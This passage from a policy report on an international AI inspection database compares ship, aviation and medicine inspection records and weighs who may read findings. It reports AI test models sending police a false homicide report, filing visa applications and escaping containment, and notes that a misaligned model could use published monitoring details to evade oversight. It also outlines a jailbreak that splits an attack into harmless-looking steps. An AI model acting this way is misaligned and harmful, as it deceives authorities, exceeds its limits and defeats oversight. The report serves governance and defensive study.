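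One study distinguishes inspectors sent by another party to the treaty from institutional inspectors, who work for a body that the treaty created or for an existing organisation. It reports that 4.9% of bilateral treaties use institutional inspectors, compared with 47.4% of multilateral ones. It explains that two countries can arrange visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

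The percentages probably refer to mechanisms rather than treaties. With only 33 treaties, a share of 4.9% is impossible. The 99 mechanisms can be split into groups of 61 and 38, and 3 of 61 is 4.9% while 18 of 38 is 47.4%. No other split of the 99 fits both figures.

The 99 mechanisms are not independent of one another, because several can belong to one treaty and negotiators often reuse provisions from an earlier one. The evidence is therefore closer to a sample of 33, or fewer. A gap of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 99 independent mechanisms, but chance is harder to rule out with a smaller sample. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report no test of statistical significance.

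Even a reliable association between the number of members and the type of inspector would not show that the number of members determines who inspects. The subject of the agreement might explain part of the difference, because the bilateral treaties given as examples concern American and Soviet weapons, while institutions such as the IAEA and the OPCW mainly check civilian industry or materials. On this reading of the figures, more than half of the multilateral mechanisms also have no institutional inspectors, so a treaty with many members does not always need them.

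The other finding that matters for a database is that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by another party. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the CTBTO's stations. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring of indicators such as electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong and would also routinely visit the most important sites.

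The ratio may depend on very few cases. If the unit is mechanisms, only 21 of the 99 had institutional inspectors. The analysis gives only the ratio, so the counts in this example are invented. If 8 of those 21 mechanisms used remote monitoring, and 3 of 65 with inspectors from another party did, the ratio would be about 8. One more mechanism with remote monitoring in the second group would reduce it to about 6.

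Another plausible reason for the pattern has little to do with institutions. A government may tolerate an international agency's camera in a civilian fuel plant but not a rival's camera at a missile base. Countries have, however, let a rival's human inspectors monitor them very closely. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

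The percentages describe which provisions treaties contain, not how well those provisions worked or how long they lasted. New START would score well for its inspections and thousands of notifications, even though the United States and Russia stopped exchanging data three years before it expired.

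## Inspection databases for ships, aircraft and medicines

Regulators of ships, airlines and medicine factories publish far more of what they find than arms-control bodies do. Before hiring a ship, a trader can look up the faults inspectors found on it, and a buyer of medicines can check whether a foreign factory passed its last inspection. Most of the details these regulators withhold could expose a firm's secrets or discourage people from reporting mistakes.

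### How a ship's record sets its next inspection

The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, has the main duty to keep it safe. Some flag states do this badly, so countries also inspect foreign ships that visit their ports, a practice called port state control. In Europe and Canada, 27 maritime authorities coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement from 1982. Russia is a suspended 28th member. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found at least one deficiency in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times for serious faults, and the authorities banned ships from the region's ports 19 times.

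The results go into THETIS, a database that the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) runs for all the member authorities. It also receives data on port calls, and every day it recalculates each ship's risk and priority for inspection, as EMSA's *Port State Control inspection Database* explains. The scoring is simple enough to do by hand. A 2019 copy of the Paris MoU's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982) gives these points:

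| Feature of the ship | Points |
|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag state on the black list of poor performers | 1 or 2 |
| Safety certificates from a poorly performing organisation | 1 |
| Poorly performing shipping company | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with 5 points is high risk. A 15-year-old bulk carrier has 3 points for its type and age. If it is registered in Cameroon, which is in the worst group on the black list, it has 5. Under a Norwegian flag it would have 3 and would normally count as standard risk. It could qualify as low risk if its company and certifying organisation performed well and inspectors had not detained it or found more than five deficiencies at any inspection in the past 36 months.

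Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, high-risk ships become due for inspection 5 to 6 months after the last one, standard-risk ships after 10 to 12 months and low-risk ships after 24 to 36 months. A port may inspect a ship once this window opens and must do so once it closes. A collision on the way to port, or a report from another member, triggers an inspection regardless of when the last one took place. Owners of low-risk ships therefore lose less time to inspections, which rewards a clean record.

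According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, an inspection of one ship may also immediately affect the scores of the company's other ships, because each score includes the company's performance. An AI database could work the same way. If inspectors found poor security at the invented developer Corvane, all of its models would move up the inspection queue, since the same staff protect them all.

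### Rankings need many inspections

The Paris MoU also places flag states on white, grey and black lists, using three years of inspections. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the norm and allows a margin for chance. A flag state goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

L = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

where N is the number of inspections. Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of 15, and inspectors detained them 44 times. Norway's ships had 23 detentions in 1,742 inspections, far below the 104 that would still have put the country on the white list. Flag states with fewer than 30 inspections do not appear on any of the three lists.

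Few AI developers would reach 30 inspections in three years. A developer that fails half of its inspections would still pass four in a row about 6% of the time, so four passes are a poor guide to the fifth result. An AI database should show individual results without ranking developers, at least at first.

### What the public can read about a ship

*Directive 2009/16/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires the European Commission to publish information on ship inspections, detentions and bans. Anyone can search for a ship by name, and researchers can download the public results in bulk. For a detained ship, the memorandum requires publication of the company's name and address, the flag state, the reasons for the detention and its length in days. The entry also shows whether the organisation that certified the ship shares responsibility for the faults. For bulk cargoes,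 it names the charterer that selected the ship, so a customer that hires a dangerous ship because it is cheap can suffer bad publicity.

Publication is quick but not immediate. Staff enter the details of a detention only after the ship is released, according to the Paris MoU (2024). The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) requires EU countries to send results to the database as soon as the inspection report is complete or the detention ends, and to validate them for publication within 72 hours. Where feasible, someone outside the inspection team must check the report before it is added to the database. Countries have until 6 July 2027 to write these rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024).

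Corvane's record took five weeks to reach its database, mostly because the company needed time to comment and remove secrets. In a ship inspection, a finding such as a broken fire door contains no secrets to remove, and the shipowner can object later. Owners can appeal against a detention, but the ship stays in port during the appeal. EMSA generally cannot change an entry unless the authority that supplied it asks in writing.

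Equasis, a separate website, collects data on ships from over 45 organisations, including five groups or authorities that inspect ships in port, according to EMSA's *Equasis app goes live*. It is free to anyone with an email address and holds records of more than 200,000 inspections around the world, according to EMSA. Since 2017 Equasis has received complaints that it shows the wrong number of detentions for some ships. *Duplicate entries on databases of PSC systems* (2022), by Intercargo, an association of bulk-carrier owners, attributes the wrong numbers to duplicate entries. Some countries belong to two regional agreements, so one inspection can probably enter Equasis twice. An AI database that combined national records would have the same problem unless each inspection had the same identification number in every record.

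Official summaries can also contain errors. One chart in the Paris MoU's annual report gives 668 detentions for 2025 instead of 688. Only 688 matches the published detention rate of 4.18%.

Names are less useful when the purpose is to learn from a dispute. In October 2025 the Med MoU (2025), the Mediterranean counterpart of the Paris agreement, opened a webpage with anonymised summaries of cases in which a panel reviewed a ship's detention. Inspectors and owners can learn how the panel reasoned without knowing whose ship was detained.

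Port inspection records cover only ships that call at a member's port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass along its members' coasts without stopping, sometimes under false flags. Ports can inspect foreign ships because the owners want to unload there. A government that controls access to its market has similar power over foreign AI developers, but little over those that stay out of that market.

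### Whether inspections and publication improve safety

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections (2008)* analysed 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. It used statistical models that account for a ship's age, type and flag, and compared successive results for the same ships in 874 repeat inspections. The number of deficiencies was 63% lower at the next inspection.

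Part of that fall may have happened without any improvement in the ships. Suppose a ship typically has four faults, but an inspector may find anywhere from two to six. If the authorities return soonest to the ships with six, they will find about four on average the next time, a drop of a third even if nobody has repaired anything. The comparison also leaves out ships that never returned to Sweden, and some owners may have kept bad ships away after a poor result. The study still supports the view that inspections get faults fixed, but 63% probably overstates their effect.

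The study also cannot separate the effect of inspecting ships from the effect of publishing the results. Equasis opened in 2000, in the middle of the study period, and a captain has to repair a dangerous fault before sailing whether or not anyone publishes it.

Publishing inspection results does not guarantee improvement. The Paris MoU's inspectors found 2.2 deficiencies per inspection in 2019 and 3.1 in 2025, and the detention rate rose from 2.99% to 4.18%, although the results were public throughout. Ships may have become worse, or inspectors may have chosen worse ships or checked more things. The Paris MoU found no particular type of fault that explained the rise.

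*Port state control inspections in the European Union (2017)* found that EU countries differed significantly in how often their inspectors found at least one deficiency or detained a ship. The numbers of deficiencies and detentions were also linked to the make-up of the inspection team. These countries share rules, training and a database, so AI institutes without common training would probably differ more. A reader comparing two AI inspections would need to know who carried them out and how large the teams were.

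### Aviation audits examine governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors ask whether a country has proper aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors, and working procedures for licensing pilots, certifying airlines and investigating accidents. A country's main score is the share of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily.

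The score matters because countries rely on one another's certificates. When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, France generally accepts the Kenyan certificates for the aircraft and crew, provided that Kenya's standards meet the international minimum. The audit helps France judge whether they do.

Other governments can use a secure ICAO website to read the detailed findings and the country's plan to correct them. The public can see the overall score and the score for each subject, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, but not which procedure failed.

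ICAO has a faster process for a "significant safety concern". This means that a country lets an airline or another certificate holder operate without meeting minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The process has four steps:

1. ICAO tells the country about the suspected problem and gives it a short time to respond.
2. A committee at ICAO reviews the evidence and the response.
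3. If it confirms the concern, ICAO alerts all member states through the secure website.
4. If the country has not resolved the concern after about 90 days, ICAO publishes it.

ICAO's auditors visited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how the country certified its airlines. In March, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand on its public website. Thailand had to recertify its airlines before ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

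ICAO did not ground any airlines itself; other governments decided how to respond, and they could act about three months before the public warning. The delay gave Thailand a chance to fix the problem quietly, but passengers kept buying tickets without the warning that foreign regulators already had. An AI database could likewise delay public warning of a dangerous weakness in a released model, as long as regulators and exposed developers learned of it at once.

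The closest AI equivalent would be an audit of Arden's AI institute rather than of Corvane. Foreign governments would learn whether the institute had enough trained testers, whether it could resist pressure from its own government, and how it handled disputed results. Such an audit could remain useful for years, while a test of Corvane 4 might be out of date after the next update.

### Confidential reports from pilots

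Pilots know about mistakes that auditors don't see. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place a few weeks earlier, but that airline had not shared the warning with other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, the space agency, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding. The system has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

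Each report has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. A NASA analyst may phone the sender to clarify what happened. The analyst then date-stamps the strip, returns it to the sender and removes other identifying details from the report. After that, NASA can no longer tell who wrote it. The public can search a database of these anonymous reports. NASA also sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

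The sender gets limited protection in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot acted inadvertently, sent the report within 10 days and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. The stamped strip proves when the report was sent. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of these with the names attached.

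Once the names are removed, nobody can return to the witness later. The approach would also be harder to apply to AI. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report without names could come from any of them, but only a few companies build frontier models, and a description of an unusual training method might identify one of them. The editors would have to remove technical details too, which might be the ones other developers need most.

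### Medicines: one inspection for many regulators

Medicine regulators inspect factories because testing a few pills from a batch cannot show that the rest are safe. The common rules, known as good manufacturing practice, cover matters such as clean air, staff training, equipment and records. The European Medicines Agency runs a database of inspection outcomes, EudraGMDP, for regulators in the European Economic Area. The database also covers wholesalers, so "GMDP" refers to good manufacturing and distribution practice.

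A factory that passes gets a certificate listing the site, the types of product and manufacturing steps covered, the inspecting authority and the date. European law requires the authority to issue it within 90 days of the inspection. The certificate carries a warning not to rely on it more than three years after the inspection. If a factory fails, the authority enters a non-compliance statement that describes the problem and the action taken, such as a recall or a ban on supplies from the site. Authorities may still allow the site to supply a medicine that patients cannot get elsewhere.

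The public can read both certificates and statements, except for confidential commercial and personal details. The public database does not include the full inspection report, which may describe a production process, a supplier or the layout of a plant. Regulators exchange these reports among themselves.

The exchange lets regulators use each other's inspections. Under a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept a Spanish inspection of a factory in Spain instead of sending its own team. The FDA can request the full report, ask questions and still inspect the factory if it sees a reason to. European regulators can use American inspections in the same way. Both sides can then send more inspectors to factories in countries where they have no trusted partner.

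Building that trust took years. FDA officials observed audits of European inspectorates, and the FDA then assessed each country's laws, training and inspection work. The agreement began to operate in November 2017 with only some EU members, and the FDA recognised the last of the 28 members at the time in July 2019. In August 2017 the two sides signed a confidentiality commitment that lets the FDA give European regulators full inspection reports, including trade secrets. Without it, the regulators would have had to rely on redacted reports.

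Under this approach, Corvane's version 4.0.2 would have a short public certificate and a detailed report for foreign regulators that had promised to keep it confidential. A regulator that distrusted the certificate could read how Arden's institute had reached its result without Corvane's competitors seeing the report.

### Which features would work for AI

| | Ships: THETIS | Aviation: ICAO audits | Medicines: EudraGMDP |
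|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Deficiencies, detentions and bans for each ship | How well each state supervises aviation | Certificates and non-compliance statements for each site |
| What the public can read | Results for named ships | States' scores and unresolved significant safety concerns | Certificates and statements, without confidential details |
| What only regulators can read | Messages between authorities | Detailed findings and plans to correct them | Full inspection reports, under confidentiality commitments |
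| Delay before publication | Up to 72 hours after entry under the new EU rules; detentions appear after the ship's release | About 90 days after other states learn of a significant safety concern | Up to 90 days after an inspection, for a certificate |
| Possible consequences | Detention, more frequent inspections, a ban from ports | Other states restrict the country's airlines | Recall, or a ban on supplies from the site |

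Much of this would be harder to reproduce for AI inspections, because the existing systems rely on technical standards that change slowly, and AI testers have no comparable standards. For example, European rules allow at most 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air in the cleanest areas of a medicine factory. Inspectors from Madrid and Boston can measure the same room and get nearly the same result.

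Risk scores need stable standards most of all. The Paris MoU can add up deficiencies found in Lisbon and Oslo over 36 months because both ports use the same list. If an AI institute replaced its break-in tests every six months, a rise in failures could mean either more dangerous models or harder tests. Three-year certificates also depend on the factory changing slowly and the rules still making sense when the certificate expires. A model's fingerprint changes with every round of training, unlike a ship's identification number, which stays the same for the ship's life.

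Other features could be introduced without an agreed test. These include a check by someone outside the inspection team, corrections only by the authority that made the entry, an inspection after a serious incident, and separate public and confidential versions of a result. A confidential channel for reporting near misses needs a trusted recipient and clear legal protection, but not a common unit for measuring AI capability.

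Mutual recognition falls in between. Regulators would eventually need similar rules, but they could first find out whether they trust each other's work. Two AI institutes could test the same model separately, exchange their full reports and investigate any differences in their results. If Arden's institute counted 12 successful break-ins and a foreign institute counted 7 on the same tasks, the institutes would need to explain the difference before either government relied on the other's certificates.

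## Who could see which records

Two institutes comparing their tests of the same model need each other's full reports, but a hospital that wants to buy the model only needs to know whether it passed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants favoured this kind of division. They would share general insights widely, restrict detailed scenarios to trusted technical bodies, and base access on security clearances or legal duties.

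| Reader | What this reader would want a record for | How access could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected developer | To fix the model and contest mistakes | It could train its next model on the test tasks |
| Host state | To regulate the developer and protect its own networks | It could shield a national champion, or use a weakness itself |
| Other member states | To check that the agreement holds and prepare defences | They could spy for their own companies or pick military targets |
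| Secretariat | To compare records, find gaps and send warnings | One break-in could expose every developer |
| National AI institutes | To rely on a test or repeat it | They could pass details to developers at home |
| Rival developers | To find out whether their models share a weakness | They could learn a competitor's plans |
| Researchers | To compare models and check the inspectors' methods | They could publish a working attack |
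| The public | To choose products and hold companies and governments to account | Attackers can read whatever the public reads |

The case for giving these readers different access is strongest for records of unreleased models. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for compulsory reports to governments on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, because a developer could otherwise train a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing it existed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes what a rival could learn from similar facts, such as how a company divides its computing power, or that it has begun a large training run long before any release. It proposes giving regulators and auditors the details and publishing summaries, some after a short delay.

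Charnock and colleagues also mention that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use a description of how it is monitored to evade that monitoring. The table does not list such models as readers, but developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so anything a database publishes may reach future models.

### Two findings to trace

The first finding is that an unreleased Corvane model succeeded in 12 of 40 simulated break-ins. The splitting trick that got past the model's safeguards might also work on other companies' models.

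For the second, suppose that another team from Arden's institute finds 2,000 H100 chips in a warehouse that neither Corvane nor Arden had declared. At half their maximum speed, these chips would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs. Both inspections end on 17 March 2028.

### The secretariat sees everything, states see conclusions

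By the evening of 17 March, the secretariat has a one-page notice about each finding, and Corvane and Arden know as well. Over the next month, only the foreign reviewers are also told. On 21 April, other governments learn that Corvane 4 does not comply, but they don't see the scores. They might have to wait for a yearly report to learn that Arden's chip declaration was incomplete. Nuclear safeguards work in roughly the same way.

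Everyone would have to trust the secretariat to judge the evidence well and to refuse if Arden asked for softer wording. The secretariat's computers would also hold records of every inspected model's unrepaired weaknesses, which would make them an obvious target for spies.

The design can also fail without a leak. If Arden rejects the conclusion, other governments have to take sides without having seen the evidence, and Arden's allies would probably believe Arden.

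### Every member sees the data

Under this design, which resembles the monitoring of nuclear tests, every member state receives the transcripts and the warehouse's address within a day. Each government can count the break-ins and assess the disputed password file itself. Several can watch the warehouse by satellite, so it would be hard for Corvane to move the chips unnoticed.

But those governments also learn the splitting trick a week before Corvane has to add its filter, so they must trust one another not to use it or leak it. If each government had a 1% chance of leaking a given record, independently of the others, a record shared with two governments would have about a 2% chance of leaking. With 100 governments, the chance would be about 63%.

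Sources might also stop supplying information even if nothing had leaked. Intelligence agencies commonly share secrets on the condition that nobody passes them on without permission, a rule that Scher and colleagues call the "originator control principle". An agency that knew about the warehouse would not tell a secretariat that forwards everything to every member. That would be a serious loss because, according to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

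### Records stay at home, the centre keeps an index

In 2024 scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, proposed that each country set up an AI authority. These authorities would cooperate, and an international body would follow in the long term (Fortune, 2024). Each authority would register the AI systems within its borders, according to Portside, and governments would need a way to discuss risks without forcing companies to share proprietary information with competitors.

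A central index could list each inspection's record number, host state, dates and status, along with the model's fingerprint. A foreign regulator with a copy of the model could then check whether anyone had inspected it, while other readers could not work out the name of an unreleased model from the fingerprint.

On 18 March only Corvane and Arden know about the 12 break-ins. A foreign institute that sees the entry can ask for the record, and Arden decides whether to send it. Thieves who broke into the central index would gain little. This arrangement may be enough for routine findings in a cooperative country.

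This arrangement works badly for the warehouse, because other governments would have to trust Arden to report its own violation. Arden had failed to declare the chips, so its government is either embarrassed or complicit, and it now controls the only record of them. It could leave the finding out of the index, or list it and never answer a request to see the record.

### Findings become public after a delay

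On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would keep a registry of serious AI security incidents, according to CNA. They want companies to report every containment failure, in which an AI system escapes the environment meant to restrict it. They also want each report to become public eventually, which they consider necessary for learning and accountability, BetaKit reports. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue AI. Even if she is right about Europe, the Act gives people elsewhere no right to see inspection results.

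The scientists' proposal concerns incident reports, but inspection findings could follow the same rule. With a one-year delay, Corvane, Arden, the secretariat and the reviewers would know both findings during that year, and everyone else could read them in March 2029. By then the findings would tell rivals little about Corvane's plans, and researchers could still check whether the inspectors had treated the company fairly. A year is far too long to withhold the warehouse finding, because the chips there could complete about 30 training runs of the forbidden size before the public heard of them.

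A year can also be too short. If Corvane had let users download the model's weights, the trick would keep working on those copies even after Corvane added a new filter to its own servers. Publication should therefore depend on whether the problem has been fixed as well as on the date. Someone then has to decide whether the fix is complete, and that person could keep a result secret indefinitely by refusing to say that it is.

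| Design | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat sees everything | Corvane, Arden and the secretariat know both findings | Foreign reviewers know too | All member states know the two conclusions |
| Every member sees the data | All member states know both findings in detail | No change, unless someone leaks | No change, unless someone leaks |
| National records, central index | Corvane and Arden know both findings | Other states can see that an inspection of a model took place, and perhaps nothing about the chips | Institutes to which Arden sent the records know the findings |
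| Publication after a year | Corvane, Arden and the secretariat know both findings | Foreign reviewers know too | Everyone knows the findings |

### Urgent warnings

Other governments would learn of either finding within a day under only one of the designs. That design would also give them a working attack, and it would still leave out the companies whose models may share the weakness. A database would need a separate warning that contains only what the recipient needs to act.

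Security staff at other developers could get a message about the splitting trick on 18 March. It would say that someone had defeated one frontier model's safeguards by dividing an attack into harmless-looking steps, and that they should check whether their own filters examine whole conversations. It would leave out Corvane's name, the scores and the exact wording that worked. The message should also say that reviewers have not yet confirmed the finding, and it should lapse if they reject the finding.

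The makers of vulnerable software may need a warning more than most governments do. In 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft and Apple, restricted access to its Mythos model so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers got similar tools. The model flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). A database open only to governments would include no list of such companies and offer no quick way to reach them.

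Warnings can be late because nobody has noticed the problem. One of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia's police a false report of a homicide, and the company hid this from them for more than two months, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. But Anthropic detected this and other incidents only in late September, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. If so, much of the delay came before the company knew. A record should give separate dates for the event, its discovery and the first warning, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not make detection faster.

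The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded in October that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was not optional, but it specified no penalties. A week later its head, Jay Clayton, said a timely reporting process still had to be developed, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

In the warehouse case, other governments need a warning and then quick answers. Under the draft treaty, a state that receives a formal question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council then calls for a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. These steps can take six days, which leaves the Council a little under six more to decide before a training run begun on 17 March reaches the limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days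 for the explanation alone, which would leave the Council less than a day.

Someone also needs the authority to send a warning. The draft lets the head of its technical body share detailed information with member states or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, a threshold that twelve simulated break-ins would hardly meet. For ordinary warnings, a much lower threshold would make sense, such as a credible risk of serious harm to others before the full record is ready.

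### Should states without frontier developers have equal access?

Accascina, a former official of the UN's development programme, asks why safety assurance available to the United States and Britain should not be available to the other 191 states. He points out that nuclear safeguards give countries without nuclear programmes an assurance none of them could have produced alone. Countries without AI developers also have hospitals and power grids that a foreign model could attack. At present, the country that hosts the developer is likely to know first. An American order of June 2026 calls for developers to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

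The risk of leaks is the main argument against equal access. The draft treaty shows the United States and China everything, while other members may get only summaries of tests. Its drafters think these two countries would insist on verifying compliance independently. But the two would also gain most from each other's commercial and military secrets, so limiting full access to them would not necessarily keep those secrets safe.

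Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could rely on what stronger states find. This works well if the stronger states are rivals and agree. If both the United States and China accept that a data centre complies, a third country has good reason to believe it. The third country most needs the evidence when they disagree, because it cannot tell which of them is right.

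Equal access to conclusions, scores, refusals and warnings would give every member most of what it needs. Access to transcripts and site addresses can be limited to fewer readers. When two members dispute a conclusion, any other member should be able to send an expert to read the evidence at the host state's institute.

### May the host state veto release?

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities judged them secure. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reported that the administration reversed that instruction in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how durable the new arrangement was. He said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of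 any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Supporters of a veto can argue that host states won't admit inspectors without one. Belfield notes that the American drug industry lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. A host state may also know better than a foreign official which details would help an attacker. A host state with a veto might at least let inspectors make a record that others could see later.

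Opponents of the veto can point to the warehouse case, in which Arden would be deciding whether to publish evidence against itself. It would have the strongest reason to use its veto when the finding was worst. Frequent vetoes would also make it hard to tell whether a given veto was protecting a secret or hiding a violation.

It seems best to let the host state redact technical details for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, with someone independent deciding on extensions. The state should have no power over the conclusion, the list of refused requests or an urgent warning. This still would not solve the problem Britain had, because a government that can stop an inspection doesn't need to block the record. Even the draft treaty has this weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block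 an inspection on its own territory.

### What may rivals learn?

In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would work toward sharing information on "dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards", according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security needed most. Trusted systems for sharing incidents and security lessons ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but they stand to gain more directly from other recommendations, such as new standards for that testing.

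Sharing records can reduce competition even when nobody steals a secret. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts what competitors may tell one another, especially about future prices, output and product launches. If Corvane's rivals learned that its retrained model was due on 30 June, they could all relax their own schedules without discussing it. A joint decision by the companies to delay their models could be unlawful even if they made it for safety reasons. A regulator's order to delay them would be easier to defend legally.

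Safety standards could also fall. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards decline across the industry. A developer that learned Corvane's safeguards had failed in 3 of 40 tests might accept the same failure rate for its own.

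Rival developers should receive a notice describing what they can learn from an inspection, without the score, the inspected developer's name or any date. The secretariat should write and send the notice so that the companies do not have to talk to one another. Where several models have the same fault, one notice could cover all of them, which would make each developer harder to identify.

### Is the public owed names?

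According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, Anthropic told the US State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. Anthropic also published a report confirming several incidents, so the public knew which developer was responsible, but the report did not name the systems its models had reached.

An organisation that an AI system broke into did nothing wrong, and publishing its name could attract further attacks. It should hear of the incident at once and decide whether to disclose it, at least until it has repaired the weakness. A public authority has a weaker claim to anonymity after the repair, since citizens may have given it their data.

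The developer's name matters to customers, investors and voters. An anonymous statement that "one model does not comply" would cast suspicion on every company and help nobody choose between them. However, companies that fear liability may report less, and participants in the workshop on risk modelling shared this worry. Early findings can also be wrong, and Corvane's failure depends on two disputed runs. A correction six weeks later might not bring back the customers Corvane had lost.

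Publishing the causes of incidents would also help with a dispute about the October letter. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign it and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If a registry published the cause of each incident, outsiders could count how many came from badly isolated test systems and how many from something harder to prevent.

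Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, thinks countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations, according to the news site Arab48. Each country can set its own fines, for example, but members would need a common rule on publishing names, because once one country publishes a name, readers everywhere can see it. A reasonable rule would be to name the developer when reviewers have confirmed a finding about a released model, and to keep voluntary reports of near misses anonymous.

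### An illustrative access table

The table below combines the four designs as an illustration. No government or organisation has adopted it. The secretariat holds the record, every member gets the main results, the most sensitive evidence stays with the institute that collected it, and the public can read a version later. "Full" means everything in that layer of the record, which never includes model weights or the test tasks. "Later" means after the model's release and any urgent fix, or after one year if the model is still unreleased.

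| Reader | Identity | Declarations | Inspection | Findings | Conclusion | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected developer | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Host state | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Secretariat | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Other national AI institutes | Full, under a duty of secrecy | Chips and computing power, without addresses | Full | Full; transcripts only at the host's institute | Full | Full |
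| Other member states | Host state and type of model; name later | Number of chips in each state | Inspectors, dates and refusals | Scores, without methods of attack | Full | Deadlines and results of retests |
| Rival developers | Type of model | Nothing | General method | How the safeguard failed | Same as the public | Which repair worked |
| Approved researchers | Name, later | Number of chips in each state, later | Method, later | Scores and test conditions, later | Later | Later |
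| The public | Name, later | Nothing | Inspectors and dates, later | Total scores, later | Later | Whether the developer met its deadlines, later |

In the warehouse case, other member states would learn within a day that inspectors had found 2,000 undeclared chips in Arden. The secretariat would have the warehouse's address, but other governments would get it only if they took part in a challenge inspection. The public would learn about the violation within a year but would not get the address.

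Readers could still work out some of what is withheld by combining the records they can see with other information. A rival that receives an anonymous warning about the splitting trick on 18 March, and learns on 27 March that Arden has restricted the release of Corvane 4, can easily guess where the warning came from. The secretariat could hide the source of a routine lesson by holding it for a few months and sending it with several others. It cannot delay an urgent warning, so Corvane would have to accept that its competitors may identify it as the source.

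## Legal protection of secrets, and how it has failed

An access table protects secrets only if the people it gives access to don't disclose what they read. Laws and contracts can require this, but which ones help depends on who would gain from a leak and how long they would benefit.

| Class | Examples | Who would gain from a leak | When the secret loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Model weights, training methods, costs, plans for unreleased models | Rival developers | Plans on the day of release; methods and weights after months or years |
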